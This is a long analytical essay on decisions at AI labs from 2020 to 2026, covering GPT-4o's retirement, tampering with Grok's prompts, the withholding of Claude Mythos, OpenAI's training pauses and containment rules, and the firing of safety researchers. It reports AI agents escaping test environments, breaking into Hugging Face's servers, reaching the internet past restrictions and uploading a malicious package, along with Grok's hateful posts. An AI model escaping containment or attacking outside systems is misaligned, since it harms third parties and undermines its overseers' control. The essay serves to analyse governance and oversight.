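OpenAI had seen signs of attachment before. In 2020 some users of the companion app Replika wrote that they needed their companions to manage depression or suicidal thoughts. In 2024, testers of a more human-sounding voice for ChatGPT thanked it more often and told it "I'll miss you" when the tests ended. That voice prompted OpenAI's joint study with MIT, which found, to the researchers' surprise, that voice made no difference to people's wellbeing. The heaviest users' conversations were more emotional and sometimes included pet names.

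None of this had shown whether people were attached to ChatGPT or to a particular model inside it. In August 2025 the name, the chat window and the old conversations stayed the same, but people still noticed that GPT-4o had been replaced and grieved over it. So at least some of them were attached to the way GPT-4o wrote. This is poor evidence of how many felt that way, because the protesters were self-selected and complaints about losing a friend were mixed with complaints about losing a tool.

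OpenAI's later figure doesn't settle the number either. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after two weeks' notice, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of daily users, so that was still hundreds of thousands of people. The figure also counts free users, who could not choose GPT-4o. If one user in 20 paid, 2% of those who could choose it would still have done so each day.

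The people who most wanted GPT-4o back may have included some of those it served worst, since warmth and constant agreement were part of its appeal. Keeping the model for subscribers pleased customers and protected revenue, but it also kept a more sycophantic model in use for another six months. Removing it abruptly was also risky for people who relied on it heavily. A slow withdrawal with plenty of warning would probably have been best, but OpenAI gave only two weeks' notice.

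In its card for GPT-5.1, OpenAI kept the emotional reliance tests it had added in October. The MIT lab that had worked on the earlier study found that GPT-5 handled simulated mental health crises much better than GPT-4o, but said it still faltered when users described feeling addicted to chatbots.

### One employee, at a quarter past three

Grok, xAI's chatbot, answers posts on Musk's social network X when people tag it. Its answers are public, so thousands of people can see at once if it starts to misbehave. Musk has promoted Grok as a "maximally truth-seeking" alternative to chatbots he considers too left-wing.

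In February 2025, users who asked Grok who spread the most misinformation found that its system prompt told it to ignore sources that named Musk or Donald Trump. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, blamed an employee who "hasn't fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". He said the employee had made the change without asking anyone, and that xAI reversed it as soon as users pointed it out. He also said Musk had not been involved (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*).

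At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on Wednesday 14 May, somebody changed Grok's prompt again. Grok began answering questions about baseball, video games and a streaming service's new name by bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, an unfounded claim that the country's white farmers are being killed in an organised campaign. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, sent it a photo from a dog show and asked "is this true?" Grok again replied about "white genocide". A chatbot's answers normally vary, but these made nearly identical points, so Golbeck concluded that someone had written them into its instructions.

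The incident lasted "a few hours", according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). xAI said an "unauthorized modification" had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, in violation of xAI's policies. Someone had bypassed the company's code review process. xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts and stop employees from changing them without review, as Newsday (2025) reported.

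xAI did not name the employee or say what they were trying to do. Musk has often made the same claims about South Africa, and the Trump administration had just flown in a group of white South Africans as refugees. That makes a political motive likely, but it isn't evidence that Musk asked for the change. On xAI's account, one person with access and no second reader was enough.

### Sixteen hours in July

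Over the Fourth of July weekend, xAI itself changed Grok's published prompt, adding instructions to assume that subjective views in the media were biased and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". The Verge reported the change on 7 July. On 8 July Grok posted antisemitic remarks about people with Jewish surnames, recommended Adolf Hitler to deal with "anti-white hate" and called itself "MechaHitler".

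Musk first said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". A few days later, xAI apologised and gave a fuller explanation, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI had updated code that prepared text for Grok, unexpectedly adding a set of old instructions. They stayed active for 16 hours, until xAI switched Grok off on X the next afternoon.

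xAI's engineers looked for the cause by ablation, removing parts of the system and watching what changed. They blamed three of about a dozen instructions. The first told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. The second told it to understand the tone and context of a post and reflect them in its reply, and the third told it to answer like a human and keep things engaging. In a thread full of hatred, matching the tone means writing more hatred, and the line about giving offence removes a reason to hold back.

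xAI's explanation leaves out the "politically incorrect" line that the company had added on purpose days earlier. xAI had a motive to omit it, because a software accident is less embarrassing than an instruction that suited the owner's wishes. But the timing partly supports the explanation. The weekend prompt had been in use for more than a day before the worst posts, while the old instructions went live only the night before them. xAI also restored permission to be politically incorrect on 15 July, and no similar outburst appears in accounts of that summer. Most likely, the old instructions were the main cause and the new line made the posts worse.

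Outsiders cannot check this properly. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, found that the line xAI blamed, about not being afraid to offend, had never appeared in the history of prompts that the company published. That history did include the instruction xAI didn't blame. The company was copying its prompts to the public page by hand.

Publishing the prompts did make a better experiment possible. The New York Times ran Grok with the prompts that xAI had used at different times and asked each version 41 political questions from a polling organisation at the University of Chicago. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* summarises the results. By 11 July, the prompt changes had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half the questions, mainly those about government and the economy. Its answers on social questions such as abortion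 still leaned left. Asked which side of American politics had been more violent since 2016, the May version declined to answer without neutral statistics, while the early July version answered that the left had been.

This is unusually good evidence that a few sentences changed the answers a model gave people, because anyone with the old prompts can ask Grok the same question with and without a given line. No one can run a similar test to see what would have happened if ChatGPT had launched in March 2023. A business version of Grok that runs without these instructions also gave more neutral answers. But the results on abortion suggest that training had fixed some of Grok's answers too firmly for a prompt to shift them easily.

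### What it cost xAI

Six days after the Hitler posts, the Pentagon's AI office announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million (CDAO, 2025). Officials had probably settled most of the terms before July, so the award doesn't show that they thought the posts unimportant. In September Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Defense Department whether Musk had received undue consideration. Her office's *Warren Questions Pentagon Awarding $200 Million Contract* (2025) quotes a former contracting official who had said that xAI's contract "came out of nowhere" when other companies had been in talks for months.

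The posts may have delayed a different deal for xAI. In August, OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to sell their models to federal agencies for a token $1 through the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the government. Wired reported that xAI had been about to get a similar agreement, and that two sources believed officials dropped it because of Grok's hateful posts. According to FedScoop's *Grok for Government appears stalled for now*, the GSA said that it was treating all companies equally and that a model's absence did not mean a final decision had been made.

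By late September xAI had its agreement, at 42 cents per agency for 18 months. A GSA official said that the agency's safety team had first tried to reproduce the reported problems, tested Grok 3 and Grok 4 for bias, and found that Grok 4 could be used within its guidelines. FedScoop's *xAI strikes GSA deal for Grok after weeks of speculation* (2025) also reported that more than 30 advocacy groups had objected to the government using Grok at all. If Wired's sources were right, 16 hours of bad instructions delayed xAI by a month or two and cost it almost no revenue. But xAI nearly lost a chance to get federal employees used to its product before its rivals did.

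The published prompts lasted longer. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, published *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) as part of a scorecard. It found that xAI was regularly publishing the full prompts for its Grok products. Anthropic had published its Claude apps' prompts since August 2024, but without the descriptions of Claude's tools. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published none for their leading models. Embarrassment had made xAI more open than most of its competitors, but they did not copy it. In its *AI Safety Index* for summer 2026, the Future of Life Institute (2026) still singled out Anthropic as the industry leader in openness about prompts.

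Publishing an AI's instructions is a weak safeguard on its own. The "politically incorrect" line in Grok's instructions was public and in the news a day before Grok praised Hitler, but xAI left it in place.

### Who could make the change, and who noticed

| Change | People needed | When the effect showed | How the company undid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled experimental | Probably a few managers, whom Google has not named | Within days, to people who went looking for a card | Published the card after about three weeks |
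| GPT-4.1 labelled non-frontier | Probably a few managers, whom OpenAI has not named | Within a day, to people who went looking for a card | Never issued a card |
| GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o | Senior managers, with engineers to carry it out | Within a day, to millions of users | Restored GPT-4o for paying users within five days |
| Grok's prompt in May | One employee | Within hours, in public | Removed the change the same day |
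| Grok's code update in July | Unknown | By the next morning, in public | Switched Grok off after 16 hours and deleted the instructions |

The companies acted fastest on the problems that the public could see most easily. That is reassuring for blatant failures like Grok's, but it is worrying that subtler ones could go uncorrected. Golbeck thought that whoever edited the prompt in May had made a mistake that caused Grok to raise the subject far more often than intended. If the same person had told Grok to mention it only when someone asked about South Africa, the instruction might have lasted for months. The New York Times needed old prompts and a set of 41 questions to measure the subtler political shifts that xAI made that summer. The effect of a label is even harder to notice, because a missing safety document doesn't produce strange answers that people can share.

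The number of people who can stop a change also matters more than the number needed to make it. The switch to GPT-5 needed far more staff than an edit to Grok's prompt, yet nobody seems to have stopped either. Having a second person review prompt edits would have been an easy fix at xAI, which promised in May to do so. It is unknown whether anyone reviewed the July update.

Even the easiest change to reverse had effects after it was reversed. A week after the posts, xAI reported that when people asked Grok 4, its new model, for its surname, it searched the web and sometimes answered "MechaHitler", because its predecessor's posts had become a popular joke. When they asked for its opinion, it sometimes looked up what Musk had said. Willison (2025) found xAI's fix in the published prompt, which had another line telling Grok to rely on its own independent analysis.

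## 2026: withheld models, pauses and dismissals

Outsiders learned about most of xAI's edits to Grok because the chatbot misbehaved. In 2026 the leading labs began to announce decisions they would once have made quietly, such as withholding a model from customers, stopping a training run or delaying its start. This makes the decisions easier to follow, but the people making the decisions knew that outsiders were watching, including Anthropic's new shareholders by the end of the year.

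### Claude Mythos Preview and the defenders' head start

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public because it was too good at hacking. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* summarises the company's account, which was that the model had found and exploited unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser without human guidance. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave a few major technology companies access so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. It offered them up to $100 million of free use. IAPS's policy brief *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* urged governments to treat such models as a national security risk requiring urgent action.

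When OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in 2019 for fear of misuse, it had much less evidence of danger than Anthropic had for Mythos, but one of the old objections returned. In *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises AI companies' claims, quoted a sceptic who complained that "you can't evaluate it yourself" and that Anthropic had not made clear how much people had helped the model. Marcus found it telling that the report covered so little of the model's general abilities, but he took the danger more seriously than the sceptic did. He wrote that Mythos probably wasn't AGI and didn't need to be to cause harm.

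Two months later, there was enough public evidence to test Anthropic's claims. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separated two skills that an attacker needs: finding a flaw in software and working out how to exploit it.

To measure how well models exploit flaws, the research group combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index. It found Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with an uncertainty range of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about three months ahead. Sceptics had pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos on several tests and that its release had caused no catastrophe. Epoch AI found that much of the apparent tie arose because some evaluators had tested an early, weaker copy of Mythos. Other tests were too easy to distinguish the two models.

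The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Across 21 notable organisations, serious flaws on record were 2.4 times the 2025 level in April and 3.6 times in May. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said frontier models, including OpenAI's, had done a year's worth of testing in under three weeks. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, rated Mythos as highly as elite human researchers.

But the companies were also spending far more on the search than before, and an older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. The best check comes from curl, a data-transfer program that its maintainers had already checked with several AI tools. Mythos found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found problems better than the earlier tools. Even so, the maintainers remarked on how few false alarms there were.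 Epoch AI concluded that Mythos probably helped most by reducing false alarms, which waste people's time.

So defenders did use the time, though the figures count recorded flaws. They don't show how many people had installed the patches by the time similar models spread.

The British government's AI Security Institute used the period to test the model. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported a significant improvement in simulated multi-step attacks. Mythos completed the whole attack on one simulated network in three of ten attempts, and no other model had ever completed it. An attacker who could try ten times at those odds would have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. But a real network may have staff who notice the failed attempts, and Quinn reported that the institute could not tell whether Mythos could do meaningful damage to well-defended systems.

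On 9 June, nine weeks after the first announcement, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class for general use. According to Anthropic's announcement, safeguards on Fable 5 sent some requests to a weaker model. The head start in hacking therefore probably lasted longer than nine weeks. Two days after the release, Epoch AI was still writing about what would happen if these abilities became widely available.

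Anthropic could not have extended that head start indefinitely by itself. If other labs had kept to the earlier trend, one of them would have matched Mythos in about November. By its own description, OpenAI had a model with similar skills on 1 September.

Restricting Mythos was a large decision that required a $100 million programme and the help of some of the world's largest companies. It also involved smaller choices, such as which companies got the model first and the threshold at which Fable 5 hands a request to the weaker model. Anthropic could change that threshold without retraining anything, and most users would not notice.

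### OpenAI stops training, twice

A company can withhold a model from customers and still fail to contain it. Gangwar (2026) notes in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a real public library of Python software. In July OpenAI disclosed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a major host of AI models, to get information they needed for a task.

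OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the company was testing the models' hacking skills and had reduced their safeguards to see everything they could do. Nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face. The testing itself did damage, months before any customer could have used the models, whereas the worry in earlier cases was that a company tested too little before a launch.

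OpenAI's first pause came in August, when it stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to release and put its largest planned training run on hold for longer, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses*. It did so because of the Hugging Face break-in and early signs that its next model, Astra, might reach the highest danger rating for cybersecurity. It also tightened the isolation of its research systems and began to monitor its models more closely. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the monitoring was expected to add 20% to computing needs. In 2023 and 2024, OpenAI's managers had routinely refused the Superalignment team's requests for extra chips. Safety work seems to have gained more computing power because of the break-in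 than it did from the company's public pledge of 20%.

The pause delayed Astra only briefly. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating that the company had been unable to rule out on 7 August. Astra was the first model OpenAI had rated Critical. With the right tools and access, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had launched it with stronger safeguards by 11 September, at most five weeks after the first public warning.

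Altman was meanwhile discussing a longer stop. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, relayed a Bloomberg report that he had told staff about possibly coordinating a voluntary safety pause with rival labs. By then, former researchers' warnings had gone viral and employees had been resigning. OpenAI was also so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. This shortage reduces what OpenAI would give up by pausing training, because it could use some of the chips to serve customers. The talk of a pause is therefore weaker evidence of what OpenAI would sacrifice for safety, though the concern may still be sincere.

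The second pause was more abrupt. On 20 September an AI agent in a training run got past restrictions meant to keep it off the live internet and reached a public chatbot service. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's report on the incident. The company stopped that run, then decided to halt all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, until it had fixed the gap and tested for others by attacking the system.

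OpenAI stopped everything because the incident undermined its safety case for the training. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a risk is acceptably low. This one assumed that the model could not reach the internet and that monitoring would catch it if it did. The incident disproved the first assumption, so any other run that relied on the same restrictions had also lost part of its justification, even if nothing had gone wrong in it.

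On 28 September, during the pause, OpenAI published its first guidelines for such documents. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings behaviour nobody predicted.

OpenAI resumed training and internal use on 1 October, after an eleven-day pause, but only announced this on 23 October. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, a Reuters story, dates the incident to 2 September, probably an error for 20 September, the date in OpenAI's report. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups that evaluate AI safety, reported that they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. Unless OpenAI had already fixed them by 1 October, it restarted with weaknesses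 it didn't know about. OpenAI had also informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, so the Hugging Face break-in was not the only case.

On 18 November OpenAI described the resulting rules. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and the company's strongest models continually test their containment for escape routes so that staff can close them. A model needs a review before it moves from research to employee use, and another before release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report, adds that a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. For research jobs, OpenAI can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

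The 35 seconds begin when a person or system gives the order. If a problem takes an hour to detect, the agent can run for an hour and 35 seconds, so the speed of detection matters far more. The reviews are probably the more important change. In late 2022, Microsoft's unreviewed trial of an early GPT-4 in India could look like ordinary product work. Under the new rules, somebody must explicitly decide even to let employees use a model.

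Stopping the first run on 20 September looks like the only small decision in this episode. It affected one job, and a few engineers could have made it quickly. The wider halt was large, and OpenAI could instead have repaired the gap and let the other runs continue. Eleven days is too short to have changed which company leads or what kind of products it sells, so any lasting effect will come from the rules.

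### Three safety researchers lose their jobs

METR was involved in another dispute that autumn. OpenAI had brought in the non-profit to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and METR published a detailed report in late August. On 9 October OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Wall Street Journal first reported the firings. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press article carried by ABC News, gives both accounts.

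OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that the three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not say what the information was.

The researchers had already published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Korbak wrote separately that he was told, without further details, that he was being fired for how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. According to the letter, he was careful to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

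These accounts disagree much more about motive than about what happened. Somebody whose job is to talk to an investigator can still send that investigator something the rules forbid. The letter also implies that some of Balesni's material was originally sensitive, so part of the disagreement may be over whether he had removed enough. To settle it, an outsider would need to know what the three sent, what the policy said and whether OpenAI had tolerated the same conduct from others. OpenAI holds most of that evidence. It may have legal reasons not to publish personnel files, but its account is hard to test because it hasn't given the details.

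OpenAI does not seem to have dismissed the employees to get rid of METR. The group was still reporting vulnerabilities in the company's systems two weeks after the firings, and in November OpenAI agreed to let it and three other evaluators work inside the company. But a company may welcome an evaluator it has invited and still object to employees who talk to it too freely.

The researchers said they feared that OpenAI's internal and public statements about the dismissals had weakened its culture of open disagreement about safety. The fear is plausible, and the researchers knew the culture well, but they had just lost their jobs and were in dispute with the company. The Associated Press article quotes no remaining employee who had kept quiet as a result. Such evidence would be hard to collect, because employees who are afraid to speak to their managers are unlikely to speak to a reporter.

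Dismissing three employees was the closest OpenAI came to a small decision that autumn. It probably took only a few managers, who could have issued a warning or moved the researchers to other work instead. It is not known whether they expected the reaction. If the researchers are right about the chilling effect, the decision could affect later launches because employees keep their objections to themselves, and nobody could trace that effect. The testers who disliked HH in April 2025 did say that something felt off, though they were overruled.

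### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed its next model by at least six weeks. Reporters disagreed about whether the company had delayed the model's release or its training. CNN reported that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan 2026) and *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson 2026) also described a delayed release. The Associated Press (Ortutay 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*) and Axios (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*) reported that Anthropic had delayed training.

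Anthropic delayed the training of its next model. According to TechCrunch's account of the essay, the most specific one, reproduced in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026), Anthropic put off pre-training, the first large run that produces a base model, from November to January. Even Johnson quotes Amodei as saying that he could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", which fits a run due to start then. A later start usually means a later release, which may be how the version about a delayed release arose.

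The difference matters for safety because a finished model whose release is delayed still sits on the company's computers, where employees and agents can use it. The Hugging Face break-in showed what an unreleased model can do from there. A model that hasn't been trained cannot escape or be stolen, but delaying pre-training does nothing about the models a company already has, and Anthropic could keep improving those in the meantime.

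Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the delay and that its purpose was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". Anthropic would use the time to improve its security and its methods for making models behave as intended. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reported that more than 100 employees were moving to safety work and that Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial". The delay is longer than OpenAI's two pauses combined (about 25 days), but OpenAI interrupted work already under way, while Anthropic postponed a start and could use the chips for other work.

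Outsiders can't easily check how much Anthropic sacrificed. Large training runs can start late for ordinary reasons, and only Anthropic knows whether this one would otherwise have been ready in November. Moving 100 people is better evidence of a sacrifice than the date, since they have to stop other work. The announcement did the company no visible harm. Anthropic had listed its shares eleven days earlier, and Nolan reported that they jumped on the news, at a time when safety researchers who had once been its closest allies were increasingly criticising it. One day's trading is weak evidence of why investors bought, but they evidently didn't expect a six-week delay to hurt Anthropic much.

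Amodei (2026) had made the general case for slowing down in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he argued that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer and that work on preventing risks needed time to keep up. The political communication scholar Dave Karpf (2026) replied in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the industry should not police itself. He agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse, but pointed out that Amodei's own company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Karpf concluded that Amodei, even if sincere, had too much at stake to set the pace.

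Karpf's objection is strongest against a slowdown that binds everybody, because that would tend to keep the leader in front. If only the leader delays, its rivals can use the time to catch up. Anthropic's six-week delay is therefore better evidence of sincerity than either essay, if the company really could have started in November. But the delay doesn't resolve Karpf's main question, because Amodei still decided alone how long it should last and how much progress would be enough to end it.

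Anthropic will also now wait 14 days before it uses a new model to help improve future ones, Gangwar reported. Labs use their newest models to write code and run experiments for the next generation. A model with a hidden fault, such as a habit of cheating on tests or quietly sabotaging some kinds of work, could pass the fault on to its successor or make it harder to find there. The wait gives people time to look for faults first.

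Two weeks is a short time to find flaws in a model. Amodei suggested that a law require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one, four to six times as long as his own company's rule. If testers take 60 days on average to find a flaw, as in the earlier example, they have a 21% chance of finding it within 14 days, 63% within 60 and 78% within 90. They can keep testing after the wait ends, but the model may write part of its successor's training code before they find the flaw.

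Without the waiting period, an engineer at Anthropic might give a new model work on its successor the afternoon it became available. This would be a small decision, made quickly, without a meeting and without expecting much to follow. The rule prevents engineers from making that decision for two weeks.

In the first days of December, there was no public sign that any rival had matched Anthropic by postponing a training run. On the day of Amodei's essay, according to The Next Web, OpenAI's Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and raise them only when they can show adequate safeguards. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets this as OpenAI also wanting to pace the frontier. But agreeing in principle is easy until a company has to stop something, and Altman had already been talking about a joint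 pause in September, the month OpenAI launched Astra.

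## How different could it have been?

If a rival releases a stronger model during Anthropic's six-week delay, the delay may change little except which company releases first. The same doubt applies to every small decision since GPT-2. A few people may have chosen quickly between real alternatives and still have changed almost nothing, because someone else was about to do the same thing. How likely that was depends on whether one asks about timing, form or final outcome.

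### Why similar models kept appearing

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, including calculus and the telephone. They suggested that an invention becomes very likely once its ingredients exist and enough able people are working on the problem. The list is weaker evidence than it looks because it omits inventions that only one person made.

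Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, applies a similar idea to AI. In a February 2025 interview with the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, he pointed out that researchers had the basic method for training neural networks long before computers were cheap enough to make it useful. Once computing power is cheap, any PhD student can experiment, so somebody will probably find the missing pieces soon. On this view, a breakthrough can't come much before computing power is cheap enough, and is unlikely to come much later.

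Chatbots fit this pattern. By November 2022 Google and Anthropic were each holding back a chatbot, Meta had released one, and two former Google engineers had launched Character.AI. Demand for other products built on language models was growing too. Microsoft's GitHub had offered a coding assistant, Copilot, since June 2021, and it had more than a million users by the time ChatGPT came out, according to *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Vu Khan, 2026).

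But these companies all built on the Transformer, which Google's researchers had published in 2017 for anyone to use, and they hired from one another. Fletcher and Vu Khan mapped the careers of about 60 leading people across some 40 organisations and found that a large share had worked in Google's research group or at OpenAI. So the chatbots were similar partly because they had a common source. If Google had kept the Transformer secret, its rivals might have needed extra years. Dafoe's argument suggests that the delay would have been limited, because cheaper computing would have helped others find the same design, but nobody can say how long it could have lasted.

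Labs usually held the lead only briefly. Quartz (2025) reported that OpenAI began 2025 as the undisputed leader but was under pressure by late January, when the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released models that matched its performance at a fraction of the cost. When GPT-5 disappointed people in August, OpenAI's chance of having the best model fell from 75% to 14% on prediction markets within an hour. By late November, Google's Gemini 3 was getting rave reviews. Some leads lasted longer. For example, it took 26 months before anyone could freely download a model of GPT-3's size, because such a model cost so much to train.

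Measurements of what models can do support the same conclusion. METR, one of the groups that evaluated OpenAI's internal systems in 2026, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task (in the time a skilled person would need) that the model completes half the time. On METR's tasks, which are mostly about software, the time horizon was about 2 seconds for GPT-2, 9 seconds for GPT-3, 36 seconds for GPT-3.5 and about 5 minutes for GPT-4. The last increase, which was eightfold, came between the release of GPT-3.5 in March 2022 and GPT-4 a year later. ChatGPT launched during that year, but the launch can't explain the increase, because OpenAI had nearly finished GPT-4 before it decided to release a chatbot.

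Progress then sped up. By February 2026 the best model METR had tested, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had a time horizon of about 14.5 hours. Horizons were growing roughly tenfold a year, doubling about every 3.6 months, up from about threefold a year before 2024. Epoch AI found a similar acceleration in several measures and dated it to the arrival in 2024 of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. It warned that the speed-up might be smaller in fields where answers are harder to check than in programming and mathematics. A new training method caused the acceleration, as far as anyone can tell, and DeepSeek matched OpenAI's first reasoning model about four months after it appeared.

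Computing power also grew throughout the period, though unevenly. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 (with a range of four to six), and that growth began well before ChatGPT. The record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and Epoch AI's list of record holders includes sites built for Google, xAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta. No single company could have stopped this growth, because five companies were driving it.

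The supply of new AI chips has grown less steadily. According to Epoch AI, quarterly additions of computing capacity have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024 (doubling every nine months), but they grew roughly sixfold in 2023, after the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4. So ChatGPT's launch may have helped speed up the trend that people cite as proof that launches don't matter. It was probably not the only cause, because Nvidia's much better H100 chip arrived at about the same time and GPT-4 was coming anyway. If OpenAI had waited until March 2023 to launch ChatGPT, some of the rush to buy chips would presumably have started a few months later.

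### What competition forces companies to do

Dafoe's 2015 paper discusses technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society more than people shape it. Constructivists, who oppose this view, study how particular people designed a bicycle or a power grid and find rival plans, accidents and dead ends. Dafoe noticed that researchers' conclusions tended to follow their methods. Those who looked closely at individuals found people making choices, while those who looked at long periods found trends. He thinks both can be right at their own scale.

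Accounts of small decisions at AI labs may overstate how much those decisions mattered. Nearly everything the public knows about them comes from interviews, testimony and internal messages, and people who read only that kind of evidence tend to conclude that individuals mattered.

Dafoe attributes the long trends to competition. A group can ignore a useful technology as long as nobody who has adopted it can threaten the group's money or safety. His main example is Japan, which by his account gave up firearms for some 200 years under a government run by samurai. In 1853 an American naval officer, Matthew Perry, arrived with steamships and cannon and demanded trade. Within about 15 years Japan had a new regime that set out to learn all it could about Western industry. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Dafoe, added that Japan could hold out so long because it was an island.

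Google's caution about chatbots ended in much the same way. Its search business, which no rival had seriously threatened in years, protected the company and let it keep Meena and LaMDA from the public for about three years. Once ChatGPT looked like a threat to search, Google announced its own chatbot within ten weeks. On this reading, the people who refused to release LaMDA had a real choice only until a competitor released a chatbot.

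Dafoe argues that military and economic competition forces people to adopt inventions, contrary to an old saying in the history of technology that an invention merely opens a door and leaves people free to enter or not. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that determinist accounts neglect how people interpret their situation. When customers wrongly believe that a bank is about to fail, for example, they withdraw their money and it fails. Jedlička is criticising forecasts of AI's future, but the point also applies to ChatGPT. The rumour that reportedly hurried OpenAI was wrong, but ChatGPT's success then gave everybody a real reason to hurry.

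Competition therefore explains companies' responses to ChatGPT much better than it explains why OpenAI launched it that month. Dafoe also believes that in pivotal moments a great deal depends on the ideas and character of the people present. He gave that as a reason for joining DeepMind to advise its leaders, though it is a convenient belief for someone in that job. The two views are compatible if competition sets the general direction but leaves a few people some freedom over dates and details.

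### If one lab had waited

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates how much one company's patience can achieve. Suppose five labs could each launch a public chatbot, and each has a 5% chance of doing so in any given month. The chance that all five hold back for a month is 0.95 to the fifth power, or about 77%. The chance that at least one launches is therefore about 23% each month, and the average wait for the first launch is about 4.4 months.

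| What the five labs do | Average wait for the first launch |
|---|---|
| All have a 5% monthly chance | 4.4 months |
| One never launches, four stay at 5% | 5.4 months |
| One stays at 5%, four cut their chance to 1% | 11 months |
| All cut their chance to 1% | 20 months |

If one lab gives up its chatbot completely, the world waits one more month. If all five labs become more cautious but none gives up, the wait grows by almost 16 months. If one lab stays eager while the others hold back, the wait falls from 20 months to 11. This was roughly the situation in 2022, when Google and Anthropic both held back until OpenAI launched.

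The model wrongly treats the labs as independent. The rumour about Claude apparently raised OpenAI's chance of launching from low to almost certain in a few days, and ChatGPT's success did the same to Google. If one launch sets off others, a single lab's decision to wait could delay chatbots by more than a month, because it also avoids provoking rivals. The model also assumes a constant monthly chance of launching, but OpenAI had already tentatively planned a chatbot for early 2023. That plan is better evidence than any invented percentage, and it suggests that without the order in November, the first mass-market chatbot would have come three or four months later.

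Most of the other small decisions that can be dated also moved events by months. Staging the release of GPT-2 kept the full model's abilities from malicious users for about four to seven months, and the LLaMA leak gave the public a good open model two or three months early. LaMDA may be an exception, because Google showed recordings of it in May 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT came out.

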